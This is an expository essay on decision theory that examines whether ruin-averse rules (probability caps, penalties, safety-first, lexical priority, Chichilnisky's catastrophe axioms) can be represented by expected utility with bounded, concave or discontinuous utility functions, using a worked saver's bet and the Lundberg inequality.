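# Whether ruin aversion reduces to a choice of bounded or concave utility

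## What ruin aversion and expected utility are, and how to test a reduction

Ruin aversion is the policy of prioritising avoiding an unrecoverable loss over getting the best average result. Examples of such a loss are bankruptcy for a firm, death for a person and extinction for a species. Some defenders of the policy offer it as an alternative to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In that theory, an agent gives each outcome a number (its utility), averages those numbers by probability, and picks the option with the highest average. A common reply is that any coherent way of avoiding ruin already maximises expected utility for some choice of numbers, perhaps logarithmic ones, bounded ones, or ones with a heavy penalty on extinction. If that is right, people who argue about ruin disagree about how bad it is, not about how to reason under risk.

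Suppose a saver owns $100,000 and nothing else, and would have no way to earn or borrow more if she lost it. Someone offers her a bet with a 60% chance of doubling her money and a 40% chance of losing all of it. The average result is $120,000, so anyone who cares only about averages would accept. If the offer stays open and she stakes everything each time, her average wealth after ten rounds is about $619,000, but that average comes entirely from a 0.6% chance of holding $102.4 million, and otherwise she has nothing. Most people would turn down even the first round, and the dispute is over how to interpret their refusal.

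### Gambles and ruin

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The outcomes must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility (Snow 1985, *Risk and Uncertainty*, an engineering dissertation). A sure thing counts as a gamble with one outcome. Ruin is a loss from which the agent cannot recover. In a model, ruin is an absorbing state, which the agent can enter but never leave.

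The best-known case for treating ruin as special comes from Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Their stock example is the gambler who loses his entire fortune and so cannot return to the game. Small risks of ruin add up. A one-in-10,000 risk looks harmless if taken once, but taking it 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of ruin, and taking it 50,000 times gives more than 99%. They therefore argue that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They add that harm which lasts forever is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh any probability of it, however small.

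The arithmetic is right for someone who keeps running the same risk, but not for every sequence of risks. If the chance of ruin starts at one in ten thousand and halves each time, the total never reaches one in five thousand. Taleb and colleagues also limit their claim to ruin for a whole society or ecosystem, though their readers sometimes apply it more widely. They grant that whether an individual risks losing everything is generally a matter of individual preferences, which comes close to conceding the reply in the saver's case.

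### Expected value and expected utility

Expected value is the average of the outcomes themselves, in dollars or lives or whatever the agent is counting. Expected utility is the average of the numbers that a utility function *u* gives to those outcomes. For a gamble *G* that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on:

EU(*G*) = p₁*u*(x₁) + p₂*u*(x₂) + …

Expected value and expected utility rank all gambles alike only when *u* is a straight line. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated the difference in 1738 with a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and pays either 20,000 or nothing, at even odds. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats for anyone, but Bernoulli thought a rich man would be sensible to buy it and a pauper would not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* recounts, because each further ducat is worth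 less to someone who already has many. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, buying the ticket raises expected utility for anyone with more than 49,500 ducats and lowers it for anyone with less.

A utility function that rises by less with each further unit of the good is *concave*. The Pratt–Arrow measure, −*u*″(w)/*u*′(w), is the usual gauge of how sharply it bends. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) describes it as the rate at which marginal utility falls at wealth w. It equals 1/(2w) for the square root of wealth and 1/w for the logarithm, so an agent with logarithmic utility is twice as risk-averse as one with square-root utility at every level of wealth.

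*Bounded* utility is different from concave utility, though people often confuse the two. A function is bounded above if it never exceeds some ceiling, and bounded below if it never falls below some floor. The logarithm is the standard example of a concave function that has neither. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) recounts how the mathematician Karl Menger's argument against unbounded utility seemed to rule out the logarithm, and how economists resisted giving up such a convenient function. The paper itself holds that Menger's argument was flawed. Boundedness also doesn't guarantee caution. An agent who assigns utility 1 to having at least $1 million and 0 to having less has bounded utility, but would stake her last $100,000 on a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the million.

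The table applies five functions to the saver's bet, with the chance of winning left open.

| Utility of wealth w | Concave? | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of doubling above which the saver accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | No (straight line) | 0 | None | 50% |
| √w | Yes | 0 | None | 71% |
| w/(w + $10,000) | Yes | 0 | 1 | 95.5% |
| log w | Yes | None | None | Never accepts |
| −1/w | Yes | None | 0 | Never accepts |

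Only the straight-line utility function implies that she accepts at 60%, so her refusal alone conflicts with maximizing expected value but not with maximizing expected utility.

Many ruin arguments count against maximising expected value but not against maximising expected utility. One traditional defence of maximising expected value appeals to the law of large numbers, by which someone who makes the same bet many times will very probably average close to its expected value per bet. That defence fails when ruin is an absorbing state, because someone ruined in round three never reaches round four. But the modern case for expected utility, set out below, doesn't rely on repetition. The physicist Ole Peters uses another example, a coin flip in which heads raises the player's wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. The average gain is 5% a round, yet one head and one tail together leave the player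 with 90% of the starting sum, and most people who keep playing lose nearly everything. *Meetup Notes*, a forum write-up of two discussion sessions on Peters's work, observes that an agent with logarithmic utility would refuse even the first flip, and its author could not find what was supposed to be wrong with expected utility.

Peters does mean to attack expected utility, though. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, propose that individuals maximise the growth rate of their wealth averaged over time, and contrast this with maximising the expectation of "psychologically transformed wealth". His critics Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Supplementary Information on "Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem"*, also take his target to be the expected utility model and, through it, all of economics. Logarithmic utility is enough to answer the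 coin flip, but to answer a proposal to replace expected utility altogether, one needs to know what expected utility assumes.

### The four axioms

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences among gambles fit expected utility exactly when they obey a few conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four:

- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two gambles. Asked to choose between $100,000 for certain and the 60% bet, the saver prefers one or is indifferent.
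- **Transitivity.** If she likes a savings account at least as much as a bond fund, and the bond fund at least as much as the bet, she likes the account at least as much as the bet.
- **Continuity.** No outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed. If she ranks ruin below $100,000 and $100,000 below $200,000, some chance of doubling, short of certainty, is good enough for her to risk ruin.
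- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers. Suppose a coin toss will first settle whether her bank fails and wipes her out; if she would keep her money over taking the bet, she should also plan to keep it should the bank survive.

Transitivity has the fewest opponents, partly because of the money pump argument. An agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option she started with and less money.

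Ruin aversion conflicts most with the continuity axiom. Many people feel that no probability of death is low enough to accept for $10. The encyclopedia's answer is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite a tiny chance of being hit by a car. That is a fair point about how people behave, but an opponent can say that crossing is a mistake. Taleb and colleagues have to reject continuity, because they treat ruin as infinitely bad, so no chance of it is small enough to accept.

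Independence has been disputed the longest. Snow notes that it does not appear explicitly in von Neumann and Morgenstern's own system; later writers found it implicit in their definition of utility. The classic counterexample comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. If the 66% chance of $2,400 that both options share becomes a 66% chance of nothing, many of the same people switch to the gamble with the $2,500 prize. Independence rules out the switch because both options changed in the same way. People seem to switch because a 1% chance of nothing feels worse when they could have been safe, which is close to the motive behind ruin aversion.

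### From the axioms to a utility function

The proof is a procedure for measuring utility, and the saver's bet is an example of it. We assign utility 1 to the best outcome under consideration, $200,000, and utility 0 to the worst, ruin. Continuity implies that for every outcome in between, there is some gamble between those two that the saver considers equally good. To find the utility of the $100,000 she has, we ask what chance of $200,000, with ruin otherwise, she would consider as good as keeping her money. If she answers 71%, then $100,000 has utility 0.71.

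Now take a more complicated gamble: a 50% chance of $100,000, a 30% chance of $200,000 and a 20% chance of ruin. Independence permits swapping the $100,000 for its equivalent, a 71% chance of $200,000 and a 29% chance of ruin. After the swap only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the total chance of the best is 0.5 × 0.71 + 0.3 = 0.655. That sum is the gamble's expected utility. Any gamble boils down in this way to a single chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst, and a higher chance is better. Since 0.655 is less than 0.71, the saver should keep her money. (The boiling down assumes that she cares only about the final probabilities. Snow lists this as an axiom of its own and remarks that it leaves out people who gamble for the fun of it.)

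The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes none of her choices. The saver's utilities for ruin, $100,000 and $200,000 could be 0, 0.71 and 1, or −100, −29 and 0. The second set seems to penalize ruin severely and the first doesn't, but both describe the same preferences. Her choices depend on the ratio of the gaps between utilities. For her, the step from ruin to $100,000 is about two and a half times the step from $100,000 to $200,000. A transformation that alters this ratio changes some of her choices, even if it keeps the outcomes in the same order. Squaring the first set, for example, lowers the utility of $100,000 to about 0.50, so she now takes the 60% bet.

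By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function's expected value ranks every gamble as the agent does. Such a function is called a *representation* of the preferences. Its utilities must be finite, so the theorem does not allow ruin to have a utility of minus infinity. That assignment would also give poor guidance, because a 1% chance of ruin and a 99% chance would both have an expected utility of minus infinity.

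### Three tests for a reduction

"Any coherent rule maximises expected utility" is a theorem if "coherent" means obeying the four axioms, but it remains open which ruin-averse rules obey them. Some results do support the claim. Snow, for example, starts from a decision maker who wants to keep the probability of ruin below a limit, and arrives at expected utility calculations in which any increasing function with a ceiling can serve as the utility function, given a suitable domain. A convincing reduction of a particular rule should pass three tests.

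**The function must rank all gambles as the rule does.** Matching a single choice is not enough. Four of the five functions in the table reproduce the saver's refusal at 60%, but at 80% the square root has her accept and the other three do not. By the theorem, a rule that breaks even one axiom cannot be matched by any utility function. A commenter on *Meetup Notes*, looking for a decision rule that would capture Peters's concern with the typical result, suggested maximising the median outcome. As the commenter noticed, this rule is indifferent between $100 for certain and a 60% chance of $100 with a 40% chance of death. If each option is mixed with a 20% chance of death, the first gives $100 with probability 80% and the second with probability 48%. The median of the second is now death, so the rule prefers the first. This change from indifference to preference violates the independence axiom,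 so no utility function fits the rule.

**Stability requires the utility function to stay the same when the available bets change.** *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) objects that a modeller encodes a person's choices in a utility function, runs the formalism, and gets the same choices back. This is a fair objection to a function that is refitted for every new kind of bet, but not to a fixed one, because a few choices then determine what the person must do in new cases. Peters's growth rule illustrates the problem. It agrees with logarithmic utility for bets that multiply wealth, but the two can disagree when bets add or subtract fixed sums. In an example of the second kind from *Meetup Notes*, a player with $30 can win $15 or lose $11 on a fair coin. Under the growth rule the player accepts, because the average change is +$2. An agent with logarithmic utility declines, because 45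 × 19 is less than 30 × 30. This helps explain how *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ford and Kay, 2023) can hold that growth-optimal rules are always incompatible with expected utility theory, even though they so often look like logarithmic utility.

**The outcomes must be describable without mentioning the gamble they came from.** Suppose a rule forbids any option with more than a 1% chance of ruin. One could treat "$200,000" and "$200,000, won by breaking the 1% limit" as different outcomes and give the second a very low utility. Expected utility would then agree with the rule, but only because the limit had been written into the outcomes. The same relabeling can make any pattern of choice fit expected utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a theory which allows it without restriction is "effectively vacuous or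 impotent as a standard of rationality". Some cases are harder to judge. If a gambler who passed up a sure thing and lost would be miserable for a year, the misery is a real difference between outcomes and can be described without mentioning the odds. A label that records only that the odds were too long fails the requirement.

Passing all three tests may not show whether a rule's utility function expresses anything the agent values. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have objected that a theorist can represent an agent as having a utility function even if the agent doesn't actually have one.

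## Capping, minimising or penalising the probability of ruin

Many ruin-averse rules refer directly to the probability of ending up below some survival level, such as the income a family needs to eat or the reserves an insurer needs to pay its claims. If *s* is the survival level and *W* is final wealth, the probability of ruin is P(*W* < *s*). For the saver with $100,000, we assume that *s* is $10,000. The table lists four ways a rule can use this probability, with the two axioms on which they differ.

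| Rule | Independence | Continuity | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the probability of ruin | Obeys | Obeys | A step at *s* |
| Maximise expected wealth minus a penalty times the probability of ruin | Obeys | Obeys | A straight line with a jump at *s* |
| Maximise expected wealth among options whose probability of ruin is under a fixed cap | Breaks | Breaks | None |
| Minimise the probability of ruin, and use expected wealth only to break ties | Obeys | Breaks | None, but two functions applied in order will do |

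### Minimising the probability of ruin

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a principle of "safety first", under which an investor minimises the probability of ruin. If ruin means having wealth below *s*, the rule's utility function is a step function equal to 0 below *s* and 1 at or above it. A gamble's expected utility is then its probability of avoiding ruin, so the safest gamble always has the highest expected utility. The function also stays the same whatever bets are on offer, and "ending with less than $10,000" describes an outcome without mentioning the gamble behind it, so the reduction passes all three tests.

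This function is odd, though. The saver would refuse the bet even if her chance of winning were 99.9% instead of 60%, and she is indifferent between keeping her $100,000 and being given another $100,000, because she is safe either way. If she owes $150,000 tomorrow and will lose everything unless she pays, the survival level is $150,000. Keeping her money then means certain ruin, so she takes the bet. She would take it even with a 5% chance of winning, when her average wealth after the bet would be only $10,000.

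Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, relate this behaviour to what political scientists call "gambling for survival". Alaoui and Penta point out that the four axioms don't require a utility function to be concave, or even continuous. The continuity axiom is about whether small enough probabilities can be outweighed, so a utility function can jump at *s* without violating it. An agent who cares only about avoiding ruin can therefore take terrible bets and still satisfy the axioms.

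A small change to the rule can undo the reduction. Investors rarely know the full distribution of their returns, so they might instead minimise the highest probability of ruin compatible with a gamble's mean μ and variance σ². When μ is above *s*, that worst-case probability is σ²/(σ² + (μ − *s*)²). Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, uses this bound to extend Roy's work on diversification to assets that all have the same mean, where minimising the bound means choosing the smallest variance. As a general rule, minimising the bound violates independence. A sure $20,000 and a sure $110,000 both have a worst-case ruin probability of zero, so the rule ranks them equal. If each is mixed half-and-half with a sure $110,000, the first becomes a coin toss between $20,000 and $110,000, with a worst-case ruin probability of 40%, even though neither result is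 below $10,000. The second is still a sure $110,000, so the tie becomes a strict preference, as it did with the median rule.

### Charging a price for ruin

A less single-minded investor might maximise expected wealth minus a penalty for the chance of ruin:

E(*W*) − *K* × P(*W* < *s*)

Here *K* is a sum of money. The matching utility function is *u*(*W*) = *W* when wealth is at or above *s*, and *u*(*W*) = *W* − *K* when it is below. If *K* is $50,000, the saver is indifferent to the 60% bet. If *K* is $1 million, she needs a 91.7% chance of doubling her money, and if it is $10 million, she needs 99.0%. However large *K* is, she would accept the bet at some probability short of certainty, as continuity requires.

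According to a theorem that Arzac takes from Harry Markowitz's 1959 book on portfolio selection, this is the only option for an investor who accepts the axioms and considers only expected wealth and the probability of ruin. Each gamble can be plotted as a point, with probability of ruin on the horizontal axis and expected wealth on the vertical. A mixture of two gambles has a weighted average of their values on both axes, so it lies on the straight line joining their points. If the investor considers the two gambles equally good, independence implies that every mixture of them is just as good. Her indifference curves must therefore be straight lines. Independence also makes them parallel, with a common slope of *K*.

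The jump at *s* affects how the investor chooses between a gamble, with one outcome below *s* and one above it, and receiving the gamble's average for certain. If the average is above *s*, the investor prefers the sure thing, which carries no penalty. If the average is below *s*, the investor prefers to gamble, because the sure thing means certain ruin. Alaoui and Penta study such reversals in general. They define two attitudes that apply when failure is likely enough. *Failure avoidance* is a willingness to take risks to reach any success, however slight, and *success attachment* is a willingness to take risks to escape any failure, however narrow. They prove that nobody can have both attitudes at the same threshold unless utility jumps there. The jump is therefore more than a convenience of notation, since one could look for it in a person's choices.

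Markowitz considered it a defect that the function implies risk-seeking below *s*. Arzac disagreed, arguing that a gamble may well be better than no change for people trying to reach a minimum subsistence level, and cited research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors.

The function's behaviour above *s* seems to me the more serious problem for anyone who wants it to represent caution. Suppose the saver may choose her stake in the 60% bet. If she stakes $90,000, she has a 60% chance of ending with $190,000 and a 40% chance of ending with $10,000, a loss of nine-tenths of her wealth. Neither outcome counts as ruin, so she incurs no penalty, and her average is $118,000. This is her best choice for any *K* above $5,000.

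Borch, in *The Utility Concept Applied to the Theory of Insurance*, objected to looking only at ruin and expected profit, since an insurer can hardly be indifferent to everything else about its profits. He proposed a smooth utility function over all profit levels instead. But a smooth function doesn't treat ruin as a special case. In Borch's own example, an insurer with quadratic utility does best to pass 86% of its business to a reinsurer. Its probability of ruin is then above 15%, although passing on everything would remove that risk and reduce expected profit only from 0.115 to 0.10.

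Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility*, add the overall probabilities of success and failure to an expected utility calculation and show that the result is equivalent to expected utility with a discontinuous utility function. For instance, a saver who needs $10,000 to survive could have logarithmic utility with an extra drop at that level. She would dislike large losses that left her above it, and dislike falling below it even more.

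### A fixed cap

Banks, insurers and regulators often prefer to cap the probability of ruin rather than penalise it. Borch describes the classical rule in reinsurance as choosing the contract with the highest expected profit among those whose probability of ruin stays below some number α. More than fifty years before Borch, the actuary Alf Guldberg wrote that α must come from subjective judgement or from outside conditions. Operations researchers call the same approach chance-constrained programming.

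No utility function represents a fixed cap, a point that Arzac credits to a later book of Borch's. An example with a 1% cap shows the conflict with independence:

- **Gamble A** gives a 98.5% chance of $200,000 and a 1.5% chance of ruin (taken here as $0). Its mean is $197,000.
- **Gamble B** gives $110,000 for certain.

A's chance of ruin exceeds the cap, so the rule selects B. Each gamble can be mixed with a safe prize of $100,000 by tossing a coin to decide between the prize and the gamble. A's mixture has a 0.75% chance of ruin, which is within the cap, and a mean of $148,500. B's mixture has no chance of ruin and a mean of $105,000. Between the two mixtures, the rule selects A's.

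A utility function *u* fits the first choice only if *u*($110,000) is greater than 0.985*u*($200,000) + 0.015*u*($0). In the second comparison, the $100,000 prize adds the same amount to both sides and cancels, so *u* fits that choice only if the opposite inequality holds. Under the penalty rule, the first choice requires a *K* above $5.8 million and the second requires a *K* below that.

The reversal also occurs over time. Suppose the saver tosses the coin first and chooses between A and B only if it lands tails. Before the toss, the cap lets her plan to take A. If the coin lands tails, she faces A's full 1.5% chance of ruin, and the cap makes her switch to B. Whether this switch is irrational is a separate question from whether a utility function can describe her choices.

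A 1% cap on the probability of ruin conflicts with continuity. The rule ranks a 99% chance of $200,000 with a 1% chance of ruin above a sure $100,000, but if the chance of ruin rises at all, even by one in a trillion, it ranks the gamble below. Up to the cap, the rule gives ruin no weight beyond its effect on expected wealth, so someone who follows it would go from no chance of ruin to a 1% chance in return for one more dollar of expected wealth. A cap therefore doesn't express the view that ruin is extremely bad, since it adds no penalty for ruin until the chance exceeds 1%, when no gain can make up for it.

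(A cap also needs a scope. Because repeated risks add up, a 1% limit on each decision is very different from a 1% limit on a lifetime.)

One can defend caps by saying that nobody means them literally. Arzac notes that advocates concede the final choice of α may depend on how much expected wealth is at stake. He recommends finding the best option under every possible cap and then choosing among the results. But a saver who would relax her cap from 1% to 1.1% for a large enough gain puts a finite value on avoiding ruin. If her choices are to obey the axioms, she must follow the penalty rule and use the cap only as a step in the calculation.

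### When a cap and a penalty select the same option

Within a single decision problem, a cap on the probability of ruin and a penalty for it often select the same option. Suppose an option maximises expected wealth minus *K* times the probability of ruin, and its probability of ruin is 3%. No option with a ruin probability of 3% or less can have higher expected wealth, because it would have scored better under the penalty. A 3% cap therefore selects the original option too. Lagrange multipliers, the standard technique for replacing a constraint with a penalty, use the same reasoning.

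Converting a cap into a penalty requires an assumption about the options. On a graph with ruin probability on the horizontal axis and expected wealth on the vertical axis, a cap picks the highest point on or to the left of a vertical line. A penalty picks the first point that a straight line of slope *K* touches as it moves down from above. If each further percentage point of ruin probability adds less expected wealth than the one before, the upper edge of the set of options bulges outwards, and a line of some slope touches it at each point. If the edge has a dent, no such line touches the points inside it, so no penalty picks those options.

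Arzac constructs a portfolio that falls in such a dent. An investor divides her money between two risky assets, with a survival level of 0.5 units of wealth. As the cap varies, it selects three portfolios:

| Share in first asset | Probability of ruin | Expected wealth | Caps that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 0.89 | 35% up to 55% |
| 67% | 55% | 0.97 | 55% up to 75% |
| 100% | 75% | 1.12 | 75% and above |

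The penalty rule chooses the middle portfolio over the top one only if the penalty for 20 percentage points of extra ruin probability is less than 0.08 units of wealth, so *K* must be below 0.4. It chooses the middle portfolio over the bottom one only if the penalty avoided by reducing that probability by 20 points is more than 0.15 units, so *K* must be above 0.75. No value of *K* satisfies both conditions. A coin toss between the other two portfolios also has a 55% probability of ruin, but its expected wealth is about 1.01, compared with 0.97 for the middle portfolio.

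An investor could remove the dent by tossing a coin to choose between portfolios. If she counts the probability of ruin before the toss, all the mixtures become options and the set of options becomes convex. Under a 55% cap, she then chooses the coin toss. Under a penalty of 0.575, the toss scores the same as the two portfolios it mixes and higher than the middle one. Dents also disappear under some common assumptions. Arzac proves that when returns are normally distributed, with means above the survival level, every portfolio chosen under a cap is also chosen under some penalty.

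A penalty for ruin that matches a limit on the probability of ruin in one problem need not match that limit in another. Bayraktar and Young (2012), in *Maximizing Utility of Consumption Subject to a Constraint*, study someone who lives off her savings and keeps part of them in a risky asset. She chooses how much to spend and invest to maximise her expected utility from spending, but the probability that she goes bankrupt before she dies must not exceed a limit. They replace the limit with a one-off utility *P*, zero or negative, that she receives if she goes bankrupt. As *P* falls further below zero, she becomes more careful and her probability of bankruptcy falls smoothly. One can therefore find the *P* that brings the probability exactly to the limit by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. They prove that such a *P* exists for any given starting wealth.

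The *P* that matches a given limit depends on starting wealth. Under a fixed *P*, a richer person is less likely to go bankrupt, so the same limit corresponds to a milder penalty. If the investor calculates *P* once and keeps to the plan, her probability of bankruptcy from then on drops below the original limit when her wealth rises and exceeds it when her wealth falls. If she instead reapplies the limit every morning, she needs a new *P* each time. This fails the stability test, because her utility function has to change with her wealth.

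In their model, a finite penalty can also sometimes have the same effect as an absolute prohibition. An investor can always avoid bankruptcy by spending nothing from now on. If bankruptcy is at least as bad as spending nothing for the rest of one's life, the best plan has no chance of bankruptcy. An observer could easily mistake an investor who follows this plan for one who treats ruin as infinitely bad.

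### Lexical priority for avoiding ruin

A person who thinks that no gain could justify any additional risk of ruin can adopt lexical priority. She chooses whichever gamble has the lower probability of ruin, and considers expected wealth only if the probabilities are exactly equal.

The rule satisfies independence. Mixing two gambles half-and-half with the same third gamble halves the differences in their ruin probabilities and in their means. Halving a difference does not change its sign, and ties remain ties, so the ranking stays the same. The 1% example therefore does not violate independence, because B has the lower chance of ruin both before and after the mixing.

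The saver's preferences violate continuity. She prefers $200,000 to $100,000, and $100,000 to ruin, but no gamble between $200,000 and ruin is as good to her as $100,000 for certain, however small the chance of ruin. No single utility function can represent these preferences, but two can if they are applied in order, with Roy's step function first and expected wealth to settle ties. Taleb and colleagues defend the idea that ruin is infinitely bad, and lexical priority is a more workable version of it because it still ranks a 1% chance of ruin above a 99% chance, which a utility of minus infinity does not.

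Borch thought that whether it is reasonable to reject continuity depends on the stakes. He recalled a Walter Scott hero who is willing to toss for "a coronet or a coffin", and doubted that everyone would play such a game if the odds were suitably adjusted. But he thought this doubt did not affect insurance, where the only outcomes are payments of money. On that view, an insurance company can trade some risk of bankruptcy for a chance of gain, even if a person would not accept any risk of death on such terms.

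Lexical priority works badly in practice because two real options nearly always differ at least slightly in their chance of ruin, so the saver almost never considers her wealth. She would give up $90,000 to reduce her chance of ruin by one in a billion.

Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, avoids this by letting options tie when they are safe enough. His case is rice farmers in the Philippines deciding how much fertiliser to use. A bad enough harvest might force a family to sell its water buffalo, and without the animal it may be unable to prepare its land and may have to give up farming it. Each technique *i* gets a safety score of

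*V*ᵢ = 1 − max[α, *F*ᵢ(*d*)]

where *d* is the disaster level of income, *F*ᵢ(*d*) is the probability of falling below it, and α is the acceptable risk. The farmer picks the technique with the highest score and breaks ties by expected profit. All techniques with a risk of α or less have the same score, so profit decides among them. If every technique is riskier than α, the farmer takes the least risky one. A bare cap gives no answer in that situation, just as a 30% cap selects nothing from Arzac's portfolios.

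Roumasset defends the rule on the grounds that farmers could follow it, by discarding techniques that are too dangerous and choosing the most profitable of the rest, whereas there is no known procedure by which they could maximise expected utility. That may well be right, but a utility function still can't represent the rule. Any α above zero caps the score, so the rule violates independence as well as continuity. With α at 1%, gamble A scores 0.985 and B scores 0.99, so B is preferred. After the mixing, both score 0.99, and A's mixture is preferred because it has the higher mean.

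A defender of the reduction can still partly answer the strict version of lexical priority. Suppose that the options someone will ever face differ in expected wealth by at most $1 million, and that their ruin probabilities, when they differ at all, differ by at least 0.1 percentage points. Then any penalty above $1 billion leads to the same choices as lexical priority. No penalty does so for all possible gambles, because the probabilities can always be closer together. But a very large penalty and an infinite one may differ only on gambles that nobody is ever offered.

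### Chichilnisky's axioms for catastrophic risk

In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000), the economist Graciela Chichilnisky tries to build a special concern for rare disasters into the axioms of choice. She objects to expected utility because, as she proves, it is "insensitive to small-probability events" whenever utility is bounded above and below. A ranking is insensitive in this sense if, for any two gambles, there is some positive probability ε such that changing the outcomes in states with a total probability below ε never changes which gamble ranks higher.

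The saver's numbers illustrate the proof. On a scale where ruin is 0 and $200,000 is 1, keeping her money had a utility of 0.71 and a more complicated gamble had 0.655. If we change the outcomes in states with total probability ε, each utility changes by at most ε, so the gap between them changes by at most 2ε. The gap is 0.055, so changing outcomes in states with a total probability below 2.75% cannot reverse her preference.

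I don't think the result supports Chichilnisky's conclusion that expected utility underestimates catastrophes. The threshold ε depends on the two gambles being compared. If their expected utilities were closer, a one-in-a-million chance of ruin could reverse the ranking, and a larger penalty for ruin makes small chances matter more. The lemma excludes only an event that matters however improbable it becomes, which amounts to excluding infinitely bad outcomes.

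Her replacement has three axioms. The ranking must be linear and continuous in the utilities that a gamble gives in each state, sensitive to small-probability events, and sensitive to large-probability events. She proves that every such ranking is a weighted average of ordinary expected utility and a "purely finitely additive" measure, which gives no weight to any bounded set of states. If the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, with probabilities that shrink towards zero, the second term can be the limit that utility approaches as the numbers increase. A gamble that brings disaster in every state after the billionth then gets the full weight of disaster in this term, although those states together are extremely unlikely.

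Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, traces the difference between her approach and expected utility to one axiom, Kenneth Arrow's Monotone Continuity. Under this axiom, changing the consequences of two actions on a sufficiently small event does not change their ranking. Like lexical priority, her approach therefore keeps linearity but gives up a form of continuity.

But the second term does not capture the saver's ruin. The saver's bet has only two possible results, and with finitely many states there is no infinite tail for the second term to act on, so the theory reduces to expected utility. Nor does a 1% chance of ruin in one numbered state affect the second term. In one of her own examples, an electricity company maximises its expected output while minimising the probability of a blackout, and she states that such a criterion satisfies the new axioms. But if the company puts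 a fixed weight on the blackout probability, the criterion is the penalty rule again, which is expected utility with a jump. If output is bounded, that rule is insensitive by her own lemma.

In *Asteroids*, Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) state that maximising the new criterion is equivalent to maximising expected utility subject to a constraint on the loss in a catastrophe. Because the criterion is linear, its weight on catastrophe presumably acts like a Lagrange multiplier and differs from problem to problem. They choose a weight of 1 in 100,000 for human extinction and acknowledge that the choice is somewhat subjective. In their calculation, this weight replaces the probability of extinction as the multiplier on its cost. A programme that halved the frequency of deadly asteroids without eliminating them would therefore leave the extinction term unchanged.

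Experiments have not settled whether people's fear of disaster takes this form. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, added a catastrophic outcome to a lottery and found evidence that fear leads some subjects to focus on it excessively. But an experimenter can offer only finitely many gambles, so there is a smallest probability of catastrophe among them, and a subject who assigns catastrophe a large enough finite penalty would also refuse them all.

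## Surviving repeated bets: exponential and logarithmic utility

The saver can limit her lifetime chance of ruin by applying the same test to each bet as it arrives, even though she doesn't know which bets are coming. The test is expected utility maximisation, with a utility function that she didn't choose and that doesn't depend on how much she enjoys money.

### A 1% limit on lifetime ruin

Count the saver's money in thousands of dollars, so that she starts with 100, and let ruin mean having nothing left. She wants at most a 1% chance of ever going broke. To achieve this she picks a positive number *a* and accepts a bet with net gain *X* only if

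E[exp(−*aX*)] ≤ 1

A loss raises exp(−*aX*) above 1 by more than an equal gain lowers it below 1. With *a* = 0.046, exp(−*aX*) is 1.58 for a loss of 10 and 0.63 for a gain of 10. An even-money bet of 10 therefore passes only if the chance of winning is at least 61.3%, the point at which the average falls to 1.

We can see why the test works by tracking exp(−*a* × wealth), which is near 0 when she is rich and equals 1 when she has nothing.

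1. It starts at exp(−100*a*).
2. Each bet multiplies it by exp(−*aX*). She accepts only bets for which that factor averages 1 or less, so its expected value never rises.
3. If she goes broke she stops betting, and the quantity stays at 1 or more from then on. If she doesn't, it is still positive.
4. Its expected value at any date is therefore at least the probability that she has gone broke by then. The expected value never exceeds exp(−100*a*), so the probability doesn't either.

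Setting exp(−100*a*) equal to 1% gives *a* = ln(100)/100, or about 0.046. The argument doesn't depend on the number of bets, so the limit holds for any number. The bets needn't be alike or even independent, as long as each one passes the test given everything that happened before it. Insurance mathematicians know the result as the Lundberg inequality, and *Discrete time risk models with m-dependent random variables* (2025) uses the same kind of proof for insurers whose claims in nearby periods affect one another.

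Suppose the saver stakes everything she has in every round, at the worst odds the test allows. She needs a 99.01% chance of winning in the first round, 99.99% with 200 at stake, and 99.999999% with 400 at stake. Her total chance of ruin rises towards 1% but never exceeds it.

The test compares two expected utilities. If her wealth is *w*, the condition is the same as

E[−exp(−*a*(*w* + *X*))] ≥ −exp(−*aw*)

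so she accepts a bet exactly when it doesn't lower the expected value of *u*(*w*) = −exp(−*aw*). This is the exponential utility function. It is concave, with a ceiling of zero and no floor, and its Pratt–Arrow measure is *a* at every level of wealth. Her risk aversion is thus fixed by her starting wealth and the limit she chose.

The test separates acceptable bets from unacceptable ones but doesn't rank them. Snow, who developed this derivation, ranks each bet by how much money the saver could take out of play for certain if she accepted it and still pass the test. Expected exponential utility gives the same ranking. On an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, she may stake up to $8,800, and a stake of $4,400 lets her take out the most.

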